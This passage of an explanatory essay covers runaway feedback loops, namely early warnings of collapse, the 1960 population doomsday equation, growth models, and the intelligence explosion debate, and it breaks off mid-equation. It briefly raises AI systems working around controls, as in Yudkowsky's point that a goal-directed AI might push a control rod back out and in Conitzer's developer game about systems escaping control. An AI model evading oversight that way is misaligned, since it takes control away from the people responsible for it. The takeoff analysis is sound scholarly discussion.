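Near a fold, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. Researchers have proposed it as an early warning of collapse. In the equation at the start, a small deviation from the upper state shrinks at a rate of 3x² − 1, which falls to zero at the fold. The table gives the time a deviation takes to shrink to 37 percent of its original size. The last column gives the variance, which measures how widely the system fluctuates under small random pushes of constant strength.

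| r | Upper state | Distance to unstable state | Recovery time | Variance (1 at r = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 5.3 | 10.5 |

Successive measurements also resemble each other more, because each deviation lasts longer. An observer could in principle detect both changes without knowing the equation. Lucarini and Bódai report that deviations in a climate model last longer as sunlight approaches the freezing threshold.

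In 2012 Lei Dai, Jeff Gore and colleagues at MIT tested the idea on yeast. The cells break down sucrose outside their walls, so most of the resulting sugar feeds their neighbours, and a population that is too sparse dies out. Each day the researchers diluted every culture by moving a small part of it into fresh medium. They diluted some cultures more than others to map the stable state, the unstable state and the fold where they meet. Fluctuations grew larger and lasted longer as the dilution approached the fold, as expected from the theory. In 2011 Stephen Carpenter and colleagues had seen similar signs in a whole lake while gradually adding predatory fish. The signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

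In both experiments, though, the researchers had caused the change and knew what to look for. Outside experiments, fluctuations can grow just because the disturbances become stronger, which gives a false alarm. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that searching the records of past collapses also misleads. In their simulations, some populations collapsed by chance without approaching a fold. The records of these populations often contained the supposed warning signs, because a chance run of bad years before a collapse looks like a slow recovery.

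Other collapses give no warning. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen found no sign of slowing down before the abrupt warmings recorded in Greenland ice from the last ice age, and concluded that random fluctuations had probably caused the jumps. In 2023 Duncan O'Brien and colleagues tested the indicators on long-term plankton records from lakes around the world. Few of the abrupt changes were the kind of transition the theory describes, and most indicators predicted change no better than chance.

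Slowing down can be expected only when conditions drift towards a fold more slowly than the system recovers. A bank run or a retry storm usually starts with a sudden shock to a system that is working normally. Bronson and colleagues say that nothing in the past suggests such a failure is possible. Testing for it is also difficult, because there are too many possible settings to search without narrowing them down first, according to Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) instead examines which combinations of queue size, traffic and retry rules make a retry storm possible. In the example with 1,000 requests a second, an engineer who knows the retry rule can calculate the threshold of 500 before anything goes wrong.

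## Why did world population and output not grow to infinity?

For thousands of years, the human population tended to grow at a rising rate. In 1960 three researchers fitted an equation to this history and found that the population would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. As that date approaches, the Earth has about 8.3 billion people. The forecast failed because people had fewer children as they became richer, which weakened the feedback loop behind the growth; famine and collapse had little to do with it.

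### How an equation reaches infinity

In exponential growth, dx/dt = ax, so the proportional growth rate a never changes. Suppose instead that the growth rate rises with x:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+ε).

The growth rate is now a·x^ε, and ε is its elasticity: if x rises by 1 percent, the growth rate rises by about ε percent of its own value. Dividing both sides by x^(1+ε) and integrating from a starting value x₀ gives

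1/x^ε = 1/x₀^ε − εat.

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero, which makes x infinite, at

t = 1/(ε·a·x₀^ε).

Since a·x₀^ε is the initial growth rate, the time to infinity is 1 divided by the product of ε and that rate. A quantity that starts growing at 2 percent a year reaches infinity in 50 years if ε is 1, 100 years if ε is 0.5 and 500 years if ε is 0.1. If ε is zero, growth is exponential and x is always finite.

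The difference is in the doubling times. With ε at 1, every doubling of x also doubles the growth rate, so the doublings take 25 years, 12.5 years, 6.25 years and so on. These times add up to 50 years, by the same series that gave the amplification formula. In exponential growth at 2 percent, every doubling takes 35 years, so x never reaches infinity.

After ten doublings, the quantity in the first example has 18 days left and must double again in the next nine. No human population can do that, because pregnancy takes nine months. The equation leaves out this loop delay by assuming that growth responds instantly to size. An equation with a finite-time singularity must therefore fail before the date it gives, but we can't tell from the equation whether the real quantity will level off, collapse or keep growing more slowly.

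### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published their equation in *Science* in November 1960. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as in the logistic equation. The three argued that people differ from fruit flies in a bottle because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may cope better with its surroundings. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

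N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The exponent corresponds to an ε of almost exactly 1. The typical error was about 7 percent, and the date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. He and his colleagues wanted governments to limit births to slightly more than two children per family.

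| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 1 October 2026 | 1,400 | 8.3 |

The formula held up for three decades. In 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday, the population was still larger than it predicted, as Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* By 2020 the formula implied growth of 14 percent a year, but actual growth was about 1 percent. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts current growth at a little under 0.9 percent a year and projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

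### More people, more ideas, more food

Von Foerster and his colleagues had no economic model. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one. An idea costs the same to invent however many people use it, and in his simplest version each person has the same chance of having one. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast:

growth rate of technology = h × population,

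where h is the inventiveness of one person.

The other half of the loop comes from Thomas Malthus. Better technology produces more food, so more children survive, and the population grows until income per person falls back to the level where births equal deaths. Land is fixed, so each extra person adds less food than the last. If land accounts for a third of the value of output, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people. The population's growth rate is then 3h times its size, which is the equation above with ε = 1.

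Kremer tested this against population estimates going back a million years. Growth averaged 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.073 percent from then until 1600. It reached about 2 percent in the 1960s.

Kremer also found something close to a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have developed technology faster and come to support denser populations. In 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Tasmania had fewer tools than the mainland, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The four regions still inhabited ranked in technology in order of their size, which Kremer calculated would happen by chance only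 once in 24 times.

However, the comparison covers only five regions, and they differed in more than size. For example, the Old World had more plants and animals worth domesticating. Kremer's model also predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, a sixth of his own estimate. The comparison supports a link from population to technology but doesn't show how strong it was.

### Richer parents, fewer children

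Kremer's full model also explains why the explosion stopped. The number of children women can bear limits how fast a population can grow, but the flow of ideas keeps growing with the number of people. Eventually technology improves faster than the population can multiply, and income per person starts to rise. At low incomes, extra money speeds population growth by keeping more children alive, but at higher incomes it goes with smaller families, so population growth slows as income rises.

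This change from high to low birth and death rates is called the demographic transition. Economists have proposed that higher wages increase the income parents give up when they spend time raising children, especially for women who can now earn more outside the home, and that parents choose to have fewer children and educate them for longer. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968. It has since fallen by more than half.

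Growth itself lowered the loop gain, as it does in saturation, but no resource had to run out first. Population growth slowed because people were better off. A forecaster in 1960 who looked for the limit in farmland or food supplies would have missed the cause of the slowdown.

### Output in place of people

Fewer births did not stop the growth of the economy. Output also pays for laboratories, machines and schools, which can improve technology. In Roodman's example, an economy doubles its labour, machines and skills, which doubles its output. If it also doubles its technology, output quadruples. With four times as much to invest, it can triple everything in the next generation, and output rises ninefold. Output thus grows from 1 to 4 to 36, which is much faster than exponential growth. Economists usually obtain steady growth by assuming that technology or the workforce grows at a constant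 rate, regardless of output.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted this kind of growth to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. His equation adds random shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions, which affect all later growth. In his preferred version, ε is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from actual output in 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the simulated futures, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

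That tiny probability depends on the equation being right, and the equation fits modern history poorly. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations. Since 1990, output has been lower than the earlier data would suggest. By the formula for the time to infinity, with ε at 0.55, an explosion in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. Output had grown only about 3.7 percent a year since 2000, enough to double. Starting from that rate, the same ε would postpone infinity to about 2068.

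Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. New inventions take time to spread, and energy and natural resources are limited. When he added a resource that production uses up to his model, output shot upwards and then collapsed. He reads the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could either grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or shrink. The Russian scholar Korotayev draws almost the opposite conclusion from similar curves. He takes the date of the singularity to mark an inflection point, after which change slows.

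### One curve or several?

Ben Garfinkel disputed the historical pattern itself in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that the early data are too poor to show a smooth acceleration. He also argued that history may consist of separate phases of growth, with jumps at the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which case fitting a single curve to it is misleading.

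Kremer's own table gives some support to the idea of phases. From 4000 to 2000 BC the population grew from 7 to 27 million, or 0.07 percent a year. From AD 600 to 1000 it grew from 200 to 265 million, which is the same rate, although the population was about fifteen times as large. With ε at 1, growth should have been fifteen times as fast, and even with Roodman's 0.55, more than four times as fast. The large increases in the growth rate came earlier, as farming spread, and after 1500.

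To test whether errors in the data matter, Roodman scaled the ancient figures down or up by amounts that reflect their uncertainty. This moved the median explosion date only to 2050 or 2043. But it shifts all the early figures in the same direction, so it is a weak test for errors that vary from one date to the next. His series also contains little independent information on early incomes. He set income at subsistence level in 10,000 BC and, for many dates before 1500, assumed that it rose with population.

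In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Roodman replied that the important question is whether ε is above zero, not whether it equals 1, since any positive value leads to a singularity. The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't address the point about phases, because fitting a single curve to a series of jumps to faster exponential growth will also produce a positive ε. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth.

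If one feedback loop has driven growth throughout, its past speed gives some evidence of when growth will next accelerate. If growth comes in phases, another jump is possible, but two or three earlier jumps are a poor basis for predicting when.

### Ideas become harder to find

Kremer's simplest model assumes that a given number of people always improve technology by the same percentage. The economist Charles Jones showed in 1995 that this doesn't fit the modern record. The number of scientists and engineers in American research had grown about fivefold since 1950, yet productivity was growing no faster. He proposed a more general equation, which can be written as

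growth rate of technology = h × R/A^β,

where R is the number of researchers and A the level of technology. If β is zero, progress never becomes harder. If β is 1, each researcher adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. For any β above zero, a constant number of researchers produces ever slower growth. To keep technology growing at a steady rate, the number of researchers must grow β times as fast.

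Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the amount of research behind it. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by 6.8 percent a year. For the whole US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

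The main dispute is over whether to measure progress in percentages. Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that productivity normally grows by constant amounts, not constant percentages. If so, part of the measured decline occurs only because the same gain is a smaller percentage of a larger total. For computer chips, measuring absolute gains turns the decline into an increase. Transistor counts rose more than three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each researcher added nearly 200,000 times as many transistors a year at the end as at the beginning.

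For the whole economy, the absolute gain in productivity per unit of research still fell, by a factor of about 12. The figures of Bloom and his colleagues imply that productivity roughly tripled while its growth rate fell by a factor of 1.8, so the absolute gain per year almost doubled. But research effort grew 23-fold. Their estimates of β agree with this, at about 0.2 for chips, which is well below 1, and 3.1 for the economy. Their measure of research effort is also open to question. They divide spending by the wages of skilled workers, and when Roodman adjusted spending for consumer prices instead, β rose to 4.0.

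Even if ideas get harder to find, growth can still explode as long as population responds to output. In Kremer's loop with land's share at one third, ε becomes 1 − β/3, which stays positive until β reaches 3. The estimate of 3.1 for β is almost exactly at that boundary, but if land's share were only a tenth, ε would be 0.69. Once higher income no longer leads to more births, growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising for some other reason. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* therefore argues that it is consistent to accept that growth accelerated in the distant past and to be unsurprised that it has not accelerated since 1880.

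Until now the number of researchers has risen because the population grew and a larger share of it went into research. That share cannot rise forever, and the UN expects the population to stop growing this century. Economic growth would then slow, unless something other than births can supply more researchers, as some economists claim AI could.

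## What is the feedback argument for an intelligence explosion?

If AI systems could do research, the number of researchers would no longer depend on births. Better AI would mean more or better researchers, who could then improve AI further. The argument for an intelligence explosion is that this loop would run away and carry AI far beyond the human level. Few people doubt that the loop is positive, but there is disagreement about its gain, because AI may become harder to improve as it advances.

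### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its classic form. Irving John Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
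3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Therefore there would be an intelligence explosion.

The first three steps are sound. If people built the machine and it designs better than they do, it can presumably design something better than itself. Good thought that step 4 followed "unquestionably", but the abstract of his paper stops at step 3. He expected such a machine by 2000 and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early.

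Step 4 also requires each improvement to yield enough further improvement to overcome the rising difficulty of finding the next one. Otherwise, each machine could be better than the last by less and less, and the series could level off slightly above its starting point. This premise is a claim about loop gain, and Good gives no reason for it in the passage.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a research organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The loop therefore doesn't require a program that rewrites its own code.

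### How large is the next step?

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) supplied the missing premise, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considered this the most crucial assumption in the argument, and was later mildly disappointed that none of the roughly two dozen commentators on his paper had concentrated on it.

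He also described how it might fail. A 10 percent increase in intelligence might yield only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The loop gain is then 0.5, and the total increase comes to about 21 percent. The table compares this case with others that start with the same 10 percent. In the table, superintelligence means a hundredfold increase, a figure Chalmers offers as an example.

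| Size of each improvement relative to the last | First three improvements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | levels off at 1.21 times the start |
| 0.9 | 10%, 9%, 8.1% | levels off at 2.65 times the start |
| 1 | 10%, 10%, 10% | 100 times the start after 49 generations |
| 1.1 | 10%, 11%, 12.1% | 100 times the start after 20 generations |

The proportionality thesis corresponds to the third row. Chalmers needs it to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. The table leaves out the loop delay, which is the time each generation takes. Forty-nine generations take about half a century if each lasts a year, but less than a year if each lasts a week.

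As evidence, Chalmers argues that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. But this compares two people at one moment, and Turing could draw on logic and electronics that others had developed. The thesis is about a long series of designers, each of whom has to find improvements that the previous ones missed.

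The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. If a quantity doubles in every generation, its logarithm rises by a fixed amount, so the same history can look explosive on one scale and steady on another. Chalmers therefore restated the argument without the word "intelligence". It needs only some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a link from that capacity to others that people care about.

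Improvements in AI may not make it much better at designing AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that recent AI systems have improved mainly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. They may not have improved as much at choosing what to investigate or recognising that an approach has failed. Chalmers had answered a general version of this objection by suggesting that a very good designer could build systems with abilities it lacks. That reply works only if a system can design AI without the missing abilities, and research seems to require them.

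Chalmers distinguishes this from what he calls a speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose computer designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. If the designers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, so computer speed becomes infinite after four years. The designers think faster but don't become more intelligent, and the calculation ignores the time needed to build a chip factory.

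### Effort divided by difficulty

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the question into one about speed:

rate of improvement = optimisation power/recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. The crossover is Bostrom's term for the point at which the system contributes more than people do. From then on, the system's progress increases the effort that goes into improving it.

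Suppose the AI does all the work and its effort is proportional to its capability. If recalcitrance stays constant, capability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever capability doubles, the system gains the same absolute amount each year. If it halves instead, each doubling takes half as long as the last. Bostrom's formula therefore shows that someone would have to measure how recalcitrance changes as capability grows, but it doesn't supply Good's missing premise.

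Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low at the decisive stage. For example, a system that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb most of what people have written, and its owners could run it on many more computers. These are one-off gains, however, and needn't continue once the system has read the available text and is using all the available computers.

Recalcitrance is also hard to infer from past progress. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* concludes that the case for falling recalcitrance is ambiguous. Falling chip prices might suggest that computers have become easier to improve, but the paper notes that production and effort grew at the same time. The growing number of researchers needed to keep up Moore's law suggests that recalcitrance has risen.

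### Is AI research like a pile of uranium?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks what a system gains by using its thinking to find better ways to think. He illustrates the question with Fermi's nuclear pile in Chicago. He says he does not intend this as an argument by analogy, but he uses the multiplication factor k to sort opinions into three groups.

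With k below one, self-improvement levels off. For example, if 1,000 units of mental work yield a return equal to their natural logarithm, the first return is 6.908. Adding that to the original work raises the return to 6.915, and a third round gives the same number to three decimal places. With k slightly above one, AI speeds up growth as earlier technologies did, in step with the rest of the economy. An explosion requires k to be well above one for the prompt part of the loop alone, in which the AI improves itself by rewriting software or obtaining more existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

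In AI research, k corresponds to the further improvement that one improvement makes possible, and the delay corresponds to the time needed to find an idea, test it, train a new system and put it to work. A better algorithm resembles a prompt neutron because it can go into use within days or weeks, while a better chip resembles a delayed neutron because it takes years to design and manufacture. If k were below one for software alone but above one for software and chips together, AI progress would run away only as fast as new chips could be designed and made. The fuel corresponds to computing power, data and the improvements that nobody has found yet.

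The comparison does not hold for this last kind of fuel. Uranium nuclei release as many neutrons late in a chain reaction as early in it, so k stays the same until the fuel heats up or runs low. But each discovery can be made only once, and if researchers find the easy improvements first, k falls with every generation. It could also rise, because better AI can take over a larger share of the research. A value of k measured today would therefore be a poor guide to its value ten generations later.

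Twice as many neutrons also cause twice as many fissions, but twice as many researchers may make some of the same discoveries, or have to wait for each other's results. Yudkowsky adds a difference that works in the opposite direction. A pile of uranium doesn't push a control rod back out, whereas an AI with goals might look for a way around an obstacle.

Fermi had also calculated that the pile would cross the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers, and he could measure how close it was. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, observes that there is no agreed way to measure the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that better data may not be enough, because people with different expectations also disagree about how AI research works and so interpret the same data differently.

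Yudkowsky thinks the returns are high, partly because of human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become drastically harder to produce. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. Even if it is right, it concerns only how hard it is for natural selection to improve a brain. Greater intelligence did not make evolution work faster, so human evolution is not an example of the loop in Good's argument.

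### One machine or a whole economy?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the loop would run inside a single machine or company. He and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in 2008. In Hanson's view, progress comes from many small inventions by people and firms that trade with and copy one another. One AI project would contribute only a small part of the improvements it used, so growth would speed up across the whole economy.

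By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson predicted in 1998 that the world economy would double every one to twelve months once machines could replace skilled workers. Hanson disputes only that one project could leave everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky answers that one feedback loop was missing throughout the history of economic growth, because people invented farming, science and computers but could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the corresponding changes to itself, so its growth curve should be steeper than any in human history. But an AI that can change its own software still needs chips, electricity and data from many other firms. Yudkowsky's picture is closer to the truth than Hanson's if most of the gain comes from software rather than from everything else.

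### What the record of science can show

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, rejected the whole idea in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence develops in a particular body, environment and culture, and that most human ability is stored outside the brain, in language, tools and books. In his view, a better brain in the same surroundings would soon reach the limits they impose.

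Defenders of the argument reply that chimpanzees raised in human families, with the same toys and teachers, don't become engineers, so the brain must matter a great deal too. Chollet's point still counts against the idea that a machine could become all-powerful by thinking in isolation, but it gives no reason to place the limit near the human level.

He also argued that science is already a self-improving system. Scientists use their discoveries to build better instruments, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet in his judgment science advances at a roughly constant rate. Suppose he is right and each step takes twice as much effort as the one before. AI research would then accelerate only if each step more than doubled the effective number of AI researchers. If the increase were smaller, each step would take longer than the last. We can't tell from the history of science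 which would happen, because a discovery in physics rarely doubles the number of physicists.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that AI might improve AI, but asks for evidence that the growth would keep accelerating for long. He considers this an extraordinary claim because good ideas become harder to find, the slowest part of a process holds back the rest, and hardware has physical limits. He finds neither Chalmers's nor Bostrom's case for such growth sufficient. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) likewise puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, and says that improving components under human direction is radically different from a process that sustains itself.

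The best answer to Thorstad is that the acceleration needn't last long. In the last row of the table, twenty generations were enough, and a physical limit reached later would not prevent them. He is right, though, that in 2024 the argument rested mostly on analogies and on examples like Turing's.

### Gradual and sudden takeoff

Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test for its speed in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output now takes about 19 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would bring far faster growth than any so far.

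Feedback can produce either gradual or sudden growth. If AI systems gradually become more useful in research, the loop gain rises in small steps and growth passes through all the speeds in between. Christiano expects this because before anyone builds a system that is great at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and companies will use it. If AI is instead almost useless for research until one last piece is in place, the gain jumps from well below one to well above it. Growth then starts suddenly, as in a reactor that goes straight past prompt criticality.

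People who expect a sudden takeoff often cite the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, but humans have built cities and spacecraft. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, while AI companies try to make every version as useful as they can, so the companies should leave fewer large gains undiscovered. This argument is persuasive for abilities that companies test and sell, but less so for abilities that appear in training without anyone looking for them.

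A smooth curve can also pass Christiano's test and still leave very little time. If each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before, a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year doubling and then a one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet the equation has output reaching infinity only four years after the four-year doubling ends. A curve of this type counts as fast only if every doubling of output more than quadruples the growth rate.

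Gradual growth isn't necessarily safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano, who has long believed in a relatively gradual takeoff, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

### The argument in late 2026

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published a new version of the argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The researchers include neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Unlike Good's definition, theirs doesn't require a machine that surpasses people at everything.

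They concentrate on software, because a better program can be used in research immediately, and they describe the loop in terms of a workforce. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, though the estimate allows for ten times fewer or more. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. If expert-level AI systems existed, one company could therefore contribute far more research than Hanson supposed. The estimate assumes that these systems would need no more computing power than today's.

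Whether so many researchers would make progress accelerate depends on the returns to research. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, research speeds up if the returns exceed one. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three the uncertainty range includes values below one. With average values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as today.

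If the doublings never stopped, they would take less than 19 months in total, so the model reaches infinity soon after the period for which its authors use it. They acknowledge that it breaks down in the limit. The model also assumes that the effective workforce grows in proportion to software quality. This assumption is close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, and they call it potentially questionable for improvements in capability. The missing premise now has numerical estimates, but they don't establish it.

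Chan and colleagues name four things that could slow or stop the loop: diminishing returns, a shortage of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs. They conclude that the gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. Three weeks later, Clark wrote in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026) that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". Chalmers uses "singularity" for the explosion itself, but Clark's statement is consistent with the paper he had co-signed only if the word means rapid technological change in general.

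In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) is more doubtful about the evidence. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The system did this without further help and then improved the result, but the new model was far weaker than the system itself. He thinks it is still unclear whether an AI could create a significantly more capable successor on its own, and that the process might fizzle out.

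If AI does take off, Conitzer sees three quite different possible outcomes. AI might become much better at digital tasks such as hacking and proving theorems. It might also run factories and robots but still reason in ways people can follow. Or it might think in concepts people can't grasp. He knows of no good framework for deciding which to expect. Knowing that the loop gain exceeds one wouldn't settle this, because the gain determines only whether growth starts.

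He also asks why two developers might both start a process that each considers too dangerous. Suppose a developer gains 1 by starting, and each start causes both developers an expected damage of 0.75. Each does better by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, each loses 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which arises with a gain of 1 whenever the damage is between 0.5 and 1. If the damage is 1.5, starting is a mistake even for a developer who cares only about itself.

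The result changes if two developers starting is no more dangerous than one, for instance because such systems either always escape control or never do. If the damage is 1.5, a developer whose rival has started gets −0.5 by joining in and −1.5 by holding back, so it joins in. If neither starts, both get 0, and neither has a reason to start. As in a bank run, there are two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

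## What would make AI research accelerate by itself?

AI progress would accelerate by itself if its growth rate kept rising while the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed the same. In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions under which automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. Newer models of AI research build on this work. In these models, whether progress accelerates by itself depends on one number, the strength of the loop in which better algorithms lead to better AI, which leads to more research.

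### Three links in a loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a feedback loop with three links. First, higher algorithmic efficiency yields a more capable model from the same computers. Efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. For example, the computation needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Second, more capable models do more of the research, which raises effective research effort. Third, more effort leads to better algorithms, which raise efficiency again.

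Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output caused by a 1 percent change in its input. The loop strength L is the product of the three:

L = r × m × c,

where r is the returns to research, m the elasticity of effort to capability and c the elasticity of capability to efficiency. Suppose 1 percent more efficiency raises capability by 2 percent, each percent of capability raises effort by 0.3 percent, and each percent of effort eventually raises efficiency by 1.5 percent. Then L is 0.9, so an improvement of 1 percent comes back as a further 0.9 percent.

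The product doesn't depend on the scale used for capability. If a different scale doubles every percentage gain in capability, c doubles, m halves and L stays the same. This removes part of the difficulty with Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which can look true on one scale of intelligence and false on another. Researchers still have to measure efficiency and effort.

The returns to research combine two effects from Jones's equation for the growth of technology. Let E be research effort:

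growth rate of A = h × E^λ/A^β.

Here β again measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and the added exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. One percent more research effort at first raises the growth rate of efficiency by λ percent. Progress becomes harder as efficiency rises, and the extra growth is gone once efficiency is λ/β percent higher than it would have been without the added effort. The returns to research, r, are therefore λ/β.

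Now let capability grow as A^c and effort as X × C^m, where C is capability and X stands for everything that comes from outside the loop, such as people and computing power. Substituting both into the equation gives

growth rate of A = h × X^λ × A^(β(L − 1)).

If X stays fixed, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises when L is below one, stays constant when L is exactly one, giving exponential growth, and rises when L is above one. The exponent β(L − 1) is the ε of the population equation, so with constant elasticities the time to infinity is again 1 divided by the product of ε and the initial growth rate. With β at 1 and an initial growth rate of 100 percent a year, efficiency reaches infinity in five years if L is 1.2 and in fifty years if L is 1.02.

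Automating all of AI research is thus not enough to make it accelerate, because returns to research could still be too low. Research could also accelerate without full automation, because L can exceed one while people remain essential, as long as their number doesn't have to grow. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" for such reasons. Two of them explain in a note for METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, that some people use the term for any feedback from AI capability to AI research and others only for a fully autonomous process.

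### Growth with a loop strength below one

AI companies don't keep their outside inputs fixed. Suppose X grows at a steady rate x. Effort then grows at x plus whatever the loop adds, which is mc times the growth rate of efficiency, g. On a path of steady growth, efficiency grows r times as fast as effort, so

g = r(x + mcg).

Collecting the terms in g gives

g = rx/(1 − L).

Without the feedback, efficiency would grow at rx. The loop multiplies this rate by 1/(1 − L), so an L of 0.9 makes long-run growth ten times as fast. The public address system amplifies a steady note by the same factor. Cunningham and colleagues don't state this multiplier, but it follows from their model if the elasticities are constant and outside inputs grow steadily.

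Growth takes time to reach the new rate. In this model, the growth rate itself follows a logistic curve:

dg/dt = λxg(1 − g/g*),

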